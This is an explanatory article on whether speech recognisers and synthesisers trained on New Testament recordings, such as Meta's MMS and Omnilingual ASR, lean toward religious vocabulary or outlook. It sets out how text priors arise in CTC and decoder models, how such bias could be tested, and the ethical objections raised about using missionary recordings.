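# Does training speech models on Bible readings shift their output toward a religious worldview, and how can one test it?

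## Why speech systems are trained on Bible readings

Developers build speech recognisers, which are programs that convert recorded speech into text, by training a statistical model on many hours of accurately transcribed recordings. English, Spanish and Mandarin have plenty of this material from audiobooks, subtitled broadcasts and parliamentary debates, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have very little. For perhaps a thousand of them, the largest body of transcribed speech is a recorded reading of the New Testament. Since 2019 researchers have used those recordings to build recognisers and also speech synthesisers, which turn text into sound.

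A speech model trained on the New Testament might carry some of the book's religious vocabulary, or even some of its outlook, into transcripts of people talking about football or the price of maize. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), developers at Meta, which built the largest of these systems, named a risk of bias towards "a particular world view". They found only a slight effect when they counted words in the transcripts. How much a recogniser could pick up from scripture depends on what the recordings contain and on how the program converts sound to text.

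### What makes the New Testament convenient

Speech systems are trained on Bible readings mainly because the Bible has been translated into so many languages. The Bible Societies' *Translation Statistics Report 2025* (2026) reports that 4,121 of the world's 7,393 languages had at least some Scripture on 1 January 2026. Wycliffe Global Alliance's *2025 Global Scripture Access* (2025) reports that translation organisations in that network have worked with at least 1,895 language communities that now have a New Testament or a full Bible. Many of these translations also exist as audio. *MaSS* (Zanon Boito, Havard and colleagues, 2019) counted 1,294 languages with both audio and text on bible.is, the website of the Christian organisation Faith Comes By Hearing.

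Missionaries have recorded Bible readings in many languages that no commercial publisher would have paid to record. Alan Black, the Carnegie Mellon University researcher who turned these recordings into a dataset for some 700 languages, said in *Bible Readings Help Create New Multilingual Dataset* (Spice, 2018) that missionaries "don't care about commercial aspects" and that their texts are probably the only written ones in some languages. Missionaries make audio versions partly because many of the intended listeners cannot read. Other religions also record their scriptures, but the Bible has been translated into more languages. Pratap and colleagues point out that the Quran was not originally meant to be translated. The Christian ethicists they consulted thought that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning.

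Verse numbering also makes Bible recordings easier to prepare for training. A speech recogniser trains on clips of a few seconds, each with its own transcript, whereas an audio Bible comes as one long file per chapter. Developers have to match each stretch of sound to its text, which is called alignment, and a language with no speech technology has no ready-made tool for this. The text of the New Testament is already divided into 27 books, 260 chapters and numbered verses of roughly a sentence each, with nearly the same numbers in every translation. Zanon Boito and colleagues used this numbering to line up eight languages with one another, so that a label such as "Matthew, chapter 1, verse 3" finds the same sentence in Basque and in Finnish. Cutting at punctuation marks works much less well. In one chapter of Matthew, the French and English segments stopped matching by the third file because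 a French sentence ended where the English one continued.

The Bible is an unusual sample of a language, though. The English reading in *MaSS* contains 176,461 words, but only 6,471 distinct ones. A speech recogniser whose only English transcripts came from this recording would have many examples of *Jesus* but none of *telephone* or *vaccine*.

### From CMU Wilderness to OpenBibleTTS

For the *CMU Wilderness Multilingual Speech Dataset*, Black (2019) matched recordings from bible.is to their text in 699 languages, producing 13,725 hours of aligned speech, or just under 20 per language. He had no native speakers to consult for most of the languages, so he used a generic table of how letters tend to sound to get a rough pronunciation of the text. A program then searched each recording for stretches that fitted. He used the best matches to train a sound model for each language, and matching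 again with that model recovered, on average, another 3,305 usable clips per language. Proper names such as Jesus, David and Abraham, which all appear in the first verse of Matthew, made the matching easier because they sound much alike across languages.

Researchers who used the dataset disagree somewhat about what is in it. Black describes single readers, mostly men, with a quiet flute or string instrument in the background. *A Corpus for Large-Scale Phonetic Typology* (2020) likewise describes one person reading plainly in most languages, but acted versions in some. *Massively Multilingual Adversarial Speech Recognition* (2019), an early speech recognition study, describes the readings as often dramatised, with sound effects and music. The descriptions probably differ because, as Zanon Boito and colleagues report, the website hosts both plain and acted versions, with one to twenty-five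 voices, and Black's script took whichever one the default link pointed to.

Smaller collections followed, such as *Snow Mountain* (2022), which offers studio recordings of the Bible in 11 Indian languages, with one speaker for each. A larger step came in May 2023, when Meta released its Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) models. Meta's *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages* (2023) explains that the team turned to religious texts because existing speech datasets covered about 100 languages at most.

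Pratap and colleagues gathered 1,626 recordings of the New Testament in 1,362 languages from Faith Comes By Hearing, goto.bible and bible.com. For the recordings that had matching text, an alignment program split the chapters into verses of about 12 seconds. A filter removed clips that didn't match the text, since some readers paraphrase or add interpretations. This left 44,700 hours of transcribed speech in 1,107 languages. The training portion averages 32 hours per language, but the amount varies widely.

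Nearly every recording has a single reader, usually a man. For 38% of the languages, the only version is a "drama" recording, which has background music, and another 11% have versions with and without music. Meta also collected 7,700 hours of Bible stories, evangelistic messages and songs in 3,809 languages, without transcripts. It used these recordings to train a program that identifies which language someone is speaking, and they supplied no text to the speech recogniser.

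*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recogniser whose training data moved partly away from scripture. The recogniser, which Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of them new to speech recognition. For 348 languages, the team commissioned 3,350 hours of recordings of native speakers responding spontaneously to prompts about topics such as friendship. Their speech contains hesitations and false starts, and differs considerably from a prepared text read aloud. Community projects in Africa and elsewhere added several thousand more hours.

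The New Testament readings nevertheless stayed in the training data, and they probably still dominate it for most languages. Keren and colleagues list 1,690 languages in the training data. The open datasets, community projects and commissioned recordings cover at most about 750 of these, assuming no language appears twice. The other 940 or so must come from the remaining partner, internal and licensed data, which spans 1,100 languages. The MMS readings are the most likely source of most of that coverage. The number of hours is less clear, because the printed total is 120,710 but the listed components add up to 177,700.

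Researchers have continued to use Bible audio since then. In *OpenBibleTTS* (June 2026), Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues assembled 3,469 hours in 37 languages, cut into 1,121,956 clips. The recordings cover both Testaments, so they average about 94 hours per language. Nineteen of the languages are African and thirteen South Asian, and some, such as Hindi and Vietnamese, have tens of millions of speakers. The source, the Open Bible platform, licenses the audio for redistribution, whereas Black could publish only an index to his recordings and a script for downloading them. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (November 2026) still describes religious recordings as among the only speech data available for many smaller languages.

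### How a recogniser gets from sound to text

Two things decide what a recogniser writes: how well a candidate text fits the sound, and how likely that text was in the first place. In English, *profits* and *prophets* sound the same. The audio of the word itself cannot separate them, so the choice has to come from somewhere else, namely the text prior, the probabilities a model assigns to different wordings before it weighs the sound. In the classical formulation,

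$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{audio}) \propto P(\text{audio} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{text}),$$

and the last factor is the text prior. Recent systems do not compute the two factors separately, which makes the prior harder to find but does not remove it. If training on scripture makes a recogniser favour religious words, this is the most direct route.

Training starts without any text. Meta points out that 32 hours per language is too little for a conventional recogniser, so both MMS and Omnilingual ASR begin with an encoder, a neural network that converts sound into lists of numbers, and train it first on untranscribed audio. The method, wav2vec 2.0, works like this:

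1. The network slices the audio into overlapping pieces of 25 milliseconds, one every 20 milliseconds, and computes a numerical description of each.
2. The training program hides some stretches of these descriptions.
3. For each hidden piece, the network has to pick out the true description from among about a hundred candidates, using the surrounding sound.

After enough rounds, the encoder's numbers capture the general regularities of human speech. MMS used about 491,000 hours of recordings for this stage. Most of them, 371,000 hours, came from the European Parliament. New Testament readings made up 55,000 hours, roughly a ninth, although the sampling scheme gave smaller collections more weight than their size alone would. Omnilingual ASR raised the total to 4.3 million hours. Scripture can influence the encoder at this stage because some sequences of sounds are more common in it than elsewhere,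 but the network does not yet produce text.

Transcripts enter at the next stage, and here designs differ. MMS uses the simpler one, connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. A single output layer sits on top of the encoder and assigns, for every 20 milliseconds of sound, a probability to each letter and to a special "blank" symbol. The program takes the best sequence, merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. So *a, a, l, blank, l* becomes "all", while *a, a, l, l* becomes "al". Many different sequences reduce to the same text, and training raises their combined probability for the correct transcript:

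$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \; \prod_t p(\pi_t \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the audio, $y$ the text, and $\pi$ any sequence of letters and blanks that reduces to $y$. Each factor depends only on the audio. The model does not use earlier letters to choose later ones, so it has no partial sentence to complete with familiar wording. This leaves less room for a text prior, but still some. The encoder uses the whole clip, and training on transcripts adjusts the encoder as well as the output layer, so the encoder can learn the spellings of frequent words.

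The alternative is a decoder, a second network that writes the transcript piece by piece and takes its own earlier output into account:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x).$$

Without the $x$, this would be the formula for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper works this way, and so does the more accurate version of Omnilingual ASR, whose decoder has 1.2 billion adjustable parameters. Such a decoder automatically acquires a text prior, which depends on its training text. Pratap and colleagues estimate that Whisper's decoder trained on about 6.8 billion words from the web. For a language whose only transcripts are New Testament verses, the decoder can learn only from those verses and whatever carries over from related languages.

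Meta thinks the religious bias it found in MMS is small because the model uses CTC, which it calls "far more constrained" than decoders in the style of language models. The formulas make this explanation plausible, but it is still a conjecture, because the MMS team did not report training such a decoder on the same readings to see whether it would lean further towards scripture.

A developer can also bolt a separate language model onto either design. The usual choice is an n-gram model, which is little more than a table of how often short runs of words occur in some collection of text. The recogniser proposes several candidate transcripts, and the program picks the one with the best combined score,

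$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the table counts. For several of their comparisons, Pratap and colleagues built such tables from Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web. So the same MMS recogniser can have quite different text priors depending on what somebody attaches to it. A table of web text should pull its output towards general language, and one built from a Bible translation would pull the other way. For a language with next to no presence on the web, scripture may be all that a developer has.

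### Error rates and FLEURS

Developers judge a recogniser against a reference transcript, the correct written text of a test recording. The word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the missing ones, $I$ the added ones and $N$ the number of words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. An example from Keren and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. They trained several recognisers without any German, then played them a German speaker asking *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"). The reference has 4 words and, with spaces, 22 characters.

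| Recogniser | Output | Word errors | WER | Character errors | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | vas comt als nekstes | 3 | 75% | 6 | 27% |
| Decoder | vas komt als nekstes | 3 | 75% | 5 | 23% |

A version of the decoder that received a few German examples first did much better, and wrote *was komt als nächstes*.

In the first row, *v* replaces *w*, *c* replaces *k*, one *m* is missing, and the misspelling of *nächstes* adds three more errors. A reader could guess the meaning, but three out of four words count as wrong. Added text also counts as an error, so error rates can exceed 100%. The smallest version of Whisper that Keren and colleagues tested had an average character error rate of 111.7% across 76 languages in Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings.

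Neither rate measures what kind of mistake a recogniser makes. Writing *prophets* for *profits* counts as one word error, the same as a harmless misspelling, and as fewer character errors than many misspellings. A system could therefore drift towards religious vocabulary without its error rate showing it.

The choice of test recordings matters just as much. Pratap and colleagues set aside the Gospel of John as test material, but this only tests a model on more scripture, often in the same voice as the training data. For most of their comparisons they therefore used FLEURS, a set of recordings in 102 languages. Its sentences come from a translation benchmark based on English Wikipedia articles, and several people read them aloud in each language. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* lists 1,509 sentences for training, 150 for validation and 350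 for testing, with an average of 2.3 recordings of each. FLEURS avoids the New Testament's subject matter, but it is still read speech, and its encyclopaedia sentences differ from the way people talk.

### Speech synthesis

Bible recordings suit speech synthesis even better than recognition, because a synthesiser needs one consistent voice, which a single reader provides over hundreds of pages. Pratap and colleagues trained a separate synthesiser for each of the 1,107 languages. If a language had several recordings, they kept one, preferring a version without music. If only a drama version existed, they filtered out the music and dropped the 15% of clips in which the pitch varied most, since many of those had several actors.

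The user of a speech synthesiser types a sentence, and the network works out how long each sound should last and generates the audio. It doesn't choose the words, so training it on Bible readings can affect the voice, pronunciation and pace, but not the message.

Speech synthesisers trained on Bible readings can be less clear when they speak other kinds of text. Pratap and colleagues had their synthesisers speak New Testament verses and FLEURS sentences, which come from Wikipedia, in 61 languages, then transcribed the audio with a speech recogniser. The character error rate was 11.1% for the verses and 11.3% for the FLEURS sentences. But the open systems that Guzmán and colleagues trained from scratch on Bible recordings did much worse on sentences from outside the Bible. These errors are garbled or mispronounced words, which a listener might mishear, but the text is still the user's. In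 a voice assistant that composes its own replies, however, a language model supplies the words.

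## What could shift: words, content or beliefs

A speech system trained on the New Testament might write religious words too often, or insert phrases or ideas from scripture that the speaker never said. If it composes its own text, that text might also express more religious beliefs. A test has to measure these effects separately, because evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

### Three hypotheses

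*Lexical over-production* means that a system writes certain words more often than people spoke them, or more often than a comparison model does. The comparison model is as similar as possible but trained on non-religious data. To test for over-production, a tester gives both models the same recordings on everyday topics, then counts words such as *Jesus*, *lord* and *spirit* in their transcripts and in the reference transcripts. More religious words from the Bible-trained model would support the hypothesis. Equal counts would be evidence against it, as would an equally large excess of ordinary words, which would suggest that the model is just less accurate.

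The result can depend on whether the tester compares the output with the reference transcript or only with the other model's output. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025) compared recognisers for Akan, a language of Ghana, on Bible readings. The model trained on such readings got about 37% of the words wrong, and the others between 47% and 95%. The errors often involved archaic terms and uncommon biblical names. A comparison model like the others would miss some religious words that people said, so a Bible-trained model that transcribed them correctly would seem to over-produce them.

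*Religious contamination* means that phrases or ideas from religious training text appear in an output whose input did not contain them. For example, a model might insert "and it came to pass" into the transcript of a weather forecast. Counting religious words would miss this, because none of those words is religious. Evidence for contamination would be passages that a reader can trace to the training text and that the comparison model does not produce from the same recording. Evidence against it would be that readers who don't know which model produced each transcript find just as many passages traceable to the training text in both sets.

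*Worldview shift* is a consistent change, caused by training data, in the beliefs or values that a system's own statements express. One could test for it by asking a conversational system, in many wordings, whether suffering has a purpose or whether prayer heals the sick. The hypothesis would gain support if the system gave more religious answers than its comparison model across all the wordings, not just in some of them.

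Over-producing religious words does not imply a worldview shift, because a transcript records what somebody else said. In Persian, Pratap and colleagues found four instances where MMS wrote the word for Jesus or the word for spirit or ghost, while the comparison model wrote neither. If the speaker said neither word, the transcript misreports the speaker, but it does not commit the system to the existence of spirits. The mistake can still do harm, since a reader may believe that the speaker made a religious remark.

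Finding no excess of religious words would also reveal little about the values in a chatbot's advice. The chatbot could start advising wives to obey their husbands without using any word from a list of religious vocabulary.

### How the text prior chooses between words

Over-production and contamination could both come from the text prior. Bayes' rule shows when the prior matters. For two candidate words $A$ and $B$ and a stretch of audio $x$,

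$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The left side is the odds of $A$ against $B$ given the recording. The first factor on the right is how much better the sound fits $A$ than $B$, and the last is the prior odds.

Suppose a recogniser's prior makes a religious word 50 times as likely as an ordinary one. The numbers here are invented.

| What the speaker said | How the sound compares | Prior | Result |
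|---|---|---|---|
| *profit* | fits *prophet* equally well | 50 to 1 for *prophet* | *prophet* wins 50 to 1 |
| *play*, clearly recorded | fits *play* 1,000 times better than *pray* | 50 to 1 for *pray* | *play* wins 20 to 1 |
| *play*, on a bad telephone line | fits *play* 10 times better than *pray* | 50 to 1 for *pray* | *pray* wins 5 to 1 |

*Profit* and *prophet* sound the same, so a recogniser can only use the prior to choose between them. If the prior favours *prophet* by 50 to 1, the probability of *prophet* is about 98%, but a recogniser that always picks the most likely word will write it every time. *Pray* and *play* sound different, so if the prior favours *pray* by the same odds, the recogniser will still write *play* when the audio favours it by more than 50 to 1.

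When speech is clear, the prior has little effect on the transcript, so a recogniser could lean strongly towards scripture and still make almost no religious errors on studio recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) explains invented text in recognisers that use a language model as their decoder the same way: when the encoder's output barely distinguishes between the candidates, the prior increasingly shapes the result. Homophones and unclear recordings are therefore useful test material. The FLEURS recordings in Meta's word count suit this purpose a little better than studio audio would, since Pratap and colleagues report that they often contain a lot of noise and echo.

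Real priors also depend on the neighbouring words. After "the company's annual", any model trained on business news will give *profit* a much higher probability than *prophet*. A model trained only on the New Testament has no such phrase in its training data. The King James Version does contain *profit*, in "what shall it profit a man", but as a verb, and the surrounding words would help little with a company report.

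### How strong the prior is in different recognisers

Most current recognisers are end-to-end, meaning that one network is trained to convert audio to text. Such a network also learns a text prior, which researchers call an *internal language model*. In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) write that the network learns this prior implicitly from its training transcripts, and that the prior reflects the transcripts' subject matter. They estimated it by removing the acoustic part of the model and looking at what the rest predicted. They then subtracted this estimate from the recogniser's scores when adding a language model for a new subject.

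That procedure needs a component that reads the recogniser's earlier output, and CTC models have no such component. *Mask the Bias* (Das, Sunkara and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction for CTC models anyway, on the grounds that end-to-end models in general tend to be biased towards the language of their training data. Researchers still disagree about whether a CTC model has much of a prior to correct.

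#### CTC models

Zhao and Bell, in *Regarding the Existence of the Internal Language Model in CTC-Based E2E ASR*, silenced random words in English audiobook recordings and counted errors on the words that remained. If a recogniser relies on the surrounding text, removing some words should make it worse at recognising the others. They first tested an older type of recogniser with language models of different sizes attached, and it was most sensitive to the missing words with the largest ones. They then tested end-to-end models, all trained on 960 hours of speech.

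| Recogniser | Word errors, nothing silenced | Word errors, 40% of words silenced | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 encoder with CTC | 4.3% | 7.1% | 2.7 |
| CTC model trained from scratch | 10.5% | 13.3% | 2.8 |
| Model trained with CTC and a decoder, using only the CTC part | 7.6% | 11.9% | 4.3 |
| The same model, using only the decoder | 8.1% | 13.3% | 5.2 |

Zhao and Bell found no strong evidence of an internal language model in recognisers trained only with CTC. Some rise is normal even without an internal language model, because silence also disturbs the sound of the neighbouring words. MMS is built like the model in the top row, so this result supports Meta's view that the design of MMS limits religious bias.

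The amount of training data matters. When Zhao and Bell trained wav2vec 2.0 on only 10 hours of speech, silencing words raised its error rate from 14.2% to 25.6%. With 100 hours, the rate rose from 6.7% to 14.1%. They suspect that the model had learned the sounds less well, rather than that it had a stronger text prior. This seems reasonable, but the test can't really separate the two explanations. The finding for 960 hours may therefore not apply to MMS, which has an average of 32 hours per language. However, MMS also learns from its other languages, so it isn't directly comparable with a model trained on 32 hours of English either.

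In *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025) did find a prior, meaning a learned bias toward certain sequences of word pieces. They trained a CTC model on audiobooks and used it, with an added language model, to transcribe TED talks. They then trained a small language model to estimate the CTC model's prior and divided this estimate out of the scores, which reduced the word error rate on the talks from 15.9% to 13.8%. A simpler correction, which treated each word piece separately, reduced it only to 14.7%, so the CTC model must have learned something about which pieces follow which.

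The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues assume that the prior in CTC models is relatively weak, and on the harder of two sets of new audiobook recordings, the choice of correction made almost no difference (4.8% against 4.9%). The choice mattered under domain mismatch, when the topic, style, speakers or recording conditions in use differ from those in training. A Bible-trained recogniser faces this mismatch whenever someone uses it for anything other than Bible readings.

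#### Units, context and added language models

Raissi, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures*, changed the text while keeping the acoustic conditions much the same. They trained several recognisers on audiobooks, then had a speech synthesiser read medical texts and cards from the fantasy game *Magic*. They also added a language model for the new subject to each recogniser.

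| Recogniser | Units and text context | Word errors, audiobooks | Word errors, medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | single speech sounds, no earlier output | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Transducer | single speech sounds, one earlier sound | 4.9% | 10.3% |
| Transducer | word pieces, all earlier output | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Attention decoder | word pieces, all earlier output | 4.3% | 12.0% |

A transducer processes audio in order, like CTC, but can also use its earlier output. The two transducers in the table behave very differently, so whether a model is a transducer matters less than how much earlier text it uses and how large its output units are. Raissi and colleagues changed both at once, so their experiment can't show which change made the results worse. MMS outputs letters, which are closer to single sounds than to word pieces. On the *Magic* cards, which have short, formulaic sentences, the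 attention decoder did nearly as well as CTC, at 4.9% against 4.6%.

An added language model can affect the output more than anything the network itself has learned. In Zhao and Bell's check on the older type of recogniser, silencing 40% of the words worsened the result by 2.8 points when the added model was a table of word pairs from the training transcripts, and by 7.6 points when it was their largest table. That is a bigger effect than they found for the decoder. A CTC recogniser with a large added language model built from scripture could therefore lean quite heavily towards religious wording, even if the underlying network hardly does.

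*Phoneme Level Language Models for Sequence Based Low Resource ASR* (2019) describes language models trained on Bible text and attached to speech recognisers for Cebuano, Javanese, Tagalog and Kazakh. On telephone conversations from the Babel collection, the usual method got between 78% and 93% of the words wrong. A method that predicted individual sounds, and could more easily produce words missing from the Bible, got 69% to 81% wrong. Telephone speech is hard to transcribe anyway, and error rates don't measure whether the wrong words were religious.

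#### Language-model decoders

The text prior is probably strongest in recognisers with a language-model decoder. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these, including Whisper, in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*. They silenced a target word or short phrase in each recording and measured how much less probable the correct wording became. Depending on the system, 33% to 49% of the single words it had transcribed correctly remained at least half as probable as before. Among the fifth of correctly transcribed targets that depended least on their own sound, the recognisers still wrote 76% to 83% after the sound was removed.

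This shows that a correct transcript can depend on surprisingly little of the relevant audio, though, as Sailor and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the decoders guessed those words from the text alone. The share of such words had no clear relation to the word error rate, so a tester can't assume that an accurate recogniser has a weak prior. A decoder trained only on scripture would presumably fill gaps with whatever is predictable in scripture.

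Larger decoders may invent more words. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that when its basic model wrote words nobody had said, nearly all the model's attention was on text rather than the audio. In an improved version, enlarging the decoder from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters cut the word error rate from 6.6% to 4.7% but raised the measure of invented words by almost half. The team links this increase to the stronger language priors of larger models. The decoder may not be the only cause, though. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) looks across the whole network for the point where the output stops depending on the audio, and treats this as necessary but not sufficient for fluent invention.

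The kind of error also helps tell the hypotheses apart. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) distinguishes errors that preserve the sound from fluent words that sound nothing like the recording. Transcribing *profit* as *prophet* preserves the sound, and many such errors would amount to over-production. Transcribing the noise of a passing lorry as a line from a psalm would be contamination.

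Omnilingual ASR can be used to test Meta's conjecture that CTC keeps the religious bias small. Keren and colleagues trained CTC and decoder versions on the same transcripts, each with the same four encoder sizes. If the decoder introduces the bias, the decoder versions should produce more religious words than CTC versions of the same encoder size when transcribing the same everyday recordings.

### Which systems could show which shift

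A speech recogniser has to choose words that fit a recording, while other speech and language systems have more freedom over their words or none. The table shows which shifts each design makes possible, not which ones anyone has observed.

| System | Lexical over-production | Religious contamination | Worldview shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC recogniser | Possible, mainly with homophones and unclear speech | Unlikely beyond short fragments | No, it makes no statements of its own |
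| CTC recogniser with an added language model | Possible, depending on the text behind the added model | Possible, with the same dependence | No |
| Recogniser with a language-model decoder | Possible | Possible, especially in noise or silence | No |
| Translator | Possible | Possible | No, but it can change the beliefs a speaker seems to hold |
| Speech synthesiser | No, the user supplies the words | No | No |
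| Conversational speech model | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A translation model composes a new sentence in another language, so it can produce fluent scripture that was not in the original. This has happened with a model for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of South America. Even then, the output is presented as someone else's words.

Bible training can shift only the voice of a speech synthesiser. Guzmán and colleagues asked people to rate synthetic speech in ten languages. EveryVoice, a Bible-trained system, got the best ratings on Bible text but did less well on encyclopaedia sentences and conversation. Listeners may find such a voice less natural on everyday topics.

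Conversational models can combine several effects. In many voice assistants, a recogniser transcribes the question, a language model writes the answer and a synthesiser reads it out. If someone asks how to increase profit and the recogniser writes *prophet*, the assistant may reply about prophets because the language model is answering the question it received. A tester can rule out this kind of error by typing the question.

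### Missing words, inherited spellings and borrowed names

A recogniser can also be affected by what scripture leaves out. The New Testament has no word for a condom or a contraceptive pill, so a model that learned a language only from its verses wasn't trained on either word. A CTC model that writes letter by letter can still spell a word it wasn't trained on from its sound, but a recogniser restricted to a fixed vocabulary can't write a word outside it. Raissi and colleagues' 200,000-word vocabulary for audiobooks lacked 0.4% of the words in a test set of audiobooks, but 8.7% of the words in the medical texts.

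For health workers, missing health terms could matter more than a few extra religious words. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)* (2026) reports tests of speech recognisers for Ghanaian languages, including Ewe, Twi and Dagbani, on recordings about adolescent health. The Bible is the largest transcribed source for these languages, and the models "inherit its vocabulary and acoustic profile". Models fine-tuned for the languages got 56% to 64% of the words wrong in the health recordings and 54% to 75% in the Bible recordings. Because these ranges overlap, overall error rates are a poor guide to how many health terms went missing. A tester would have to check for the health terms directly, since a list of religious words would not show that they were missing.

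Training on Bible readings could also shift spelling. Keren and colleagues found that inconsistent spellings were common in the transcripts they commissioned, because many smaller languages have no single written standard and some use several writing systems. Where missionaries devised one of the competing spellings, a recogniser trained on their New Testament will tend to reproduce it. It would then use the mission's spelling even when transcribing people who spell differently, and a test based on their own spelling would count those words as errors. This may affect which spelling survives, but it adds no religious content to a transcript. The effect is inferred from how the models learn, and researchers have not measured it.

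Bible translators also sometimes took their words for God, the devil and the soul from local religion. The Yoruba Bible calls the devil *Èṣù*, the name of a deity in traditional Yoruba religion. A speech recogniser writes *Èṣù* whether the speaker means the deity or the devil, so the transcript doesn't change. But a translation system trained on parallel Yoruba and English Bibles might translate a worshipper's praise of Èṣù as praise of the devil.

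The opposite problem arises where the translators introduced a new Christian term and avoided the traditional one. A recogniser would then have no examples of the traditional word and might replace it with a similar-sounding word it knows. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, cites a related observation about translation, that parallel Bibles teach a system how to translate "Cain fought with Abel" but don't help with concepts specific to other cultures.

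### Objections that go beyond bias

Pratap and colleagues justified using the New Testament mainly by citing the consultation with Christian ethicists and the slight effect they found in their word count. They also cited a long history of research that had used the Bible for translation and speech synthesis. Their practical aim was to extend speech technology to more languages, because it covers so few that it may be adding to the pressure on the others.

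Hutchinson, a researcher at Google, argues that model bias is only one of the ethical questions. The others would remain even if a developer showed that a recogniser produces no excess religious words. Some concern where the data comes from, such as whether the readers consented to this use of their voices, whether the translators were paid fairly, and what a missionary organisation will do with the money if a developer buys the texts from it. Developers may also lack permission to use the texts. Masakhane, an African language-technology project, trained translation models on texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses until it received legal advice in 2023 that this breached copyright. It then asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused.

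Other questions are about power, because missionaries translated the Bible into many of these languages to convert the speakers, often alongside colonial rule. Hutchinson cites scholars who argue that successful evangelism displaces or transforms traditional beliefs, and the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, who calls the encounter cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this description fits some cases but may be too strong for others. Some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missions' Christianity.

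Hutchinson isn't persuaded by precedent either. Long use would be better evidence that the practice is acceptable, Hutchinson argues, if the researchers examined their own assumptions more often and came from more of the cultures involved. *Modeling the Sacred* surveyed the field's main paper archive and found thousands of papers that mention religious texts. Those that describe the Bible mostly praise its size, availability and number of languages, and seldom mention that it is a religious book. Of the 88 papers on the Bible that Hutchinson read more closely, 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language.

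The same objection applies to the consultation with ethicists, although Hutchinson doesn't make it in these terms. Christian ethicists can judge whether the project is likely to offend Christians, but they are less able to speak for people whose traditional religion the missionaries set out to replace. The only speech technology in those people's language may now be trained on the Bible.

Hutchinson credits Pratap and colleagues at Meta with discussing the ethics of using religious texts, which few papers do, but finds their bias analysis short on detail and too dependent on one comparison dataset, derived from English Wikipedia. Hutchinson asks researchers to talk to the religious and language communities concerned, and doesn't try to settle whether the benefits of such systems outweigh the objections. The Meta team could not find speakers of most of the languages it analysed, so it had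 to pick out "religious" words automatically and had little chance of hearing about any concern other than bias.

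## Choosing the comparison model and the test recordings

Hutchinson criticises Meta for relying on a single comparison dataset. With only one comparison, it can be hard to tell why two models differ. Suppose a Bible-trained recogniser writes *lord* twice as often as a model trained on encyclopaedia sentences. The cause might be the subject matter of scripture, or it might be the recordings. The Bible-trained model was probably trained on one man reading in a studio, and the other on many people with ordinary microphones. A model trained on one voice tends to transcribe other voices less accurately, so it writes more wrong words of every kind, including religious ones.

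A fair comparison must therefore account for domain mismatch as well as religion. Bible recordings usually differ from other speech in topic, style, number of readers, sound quality and range of vocabulary all at once.

### How Bible recordings differ from other speech

A recogniser can fail badly on everyday speech even if its training recordings have nothing to do with the Bible. In *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, Bartley and Ragni (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on 39 hours of literary recordings in Cornish, all by one reader. The model got 7.7% of the words wrong on similar recordings and 72.6% wrong on an interview, a drop they attribute mainly to the single reader. The interview lasted only five minutes, so the exact figure means little, but if a Bible-trained model showed a drop this large, scripture would appear to be the cause.

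In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the number of readers more carefully. They trained English speech recognisers on up to 40 hours of audiobooks read by a single American volunteer. More hours steadily reduced the errors on other American speakers, but the character error rate on non-native accents stayed at around 20%. When they fixed the total at five hours and raised the number of readers from one to 15, the error rate on those accents fell from 19.8% to 15.6%. A comparison model trained on more readers than a Bible-trained one would have the same advantage, whatever they read.

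Vocabulary differs too. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) drew a ten-hour sample of English audiobooks with 97,355 words, 12,108 of them distinct. The English Bible reading that Zanon Boito and colleagues counted is nearly twice as long but has about half as many distinct words. When Berrebbi and colleagues spread the ten hours over 251 readers instead of 24, the number of distinct words rose only to 13,098, so a tester can vary the readers and the vocabulary more or less separately.

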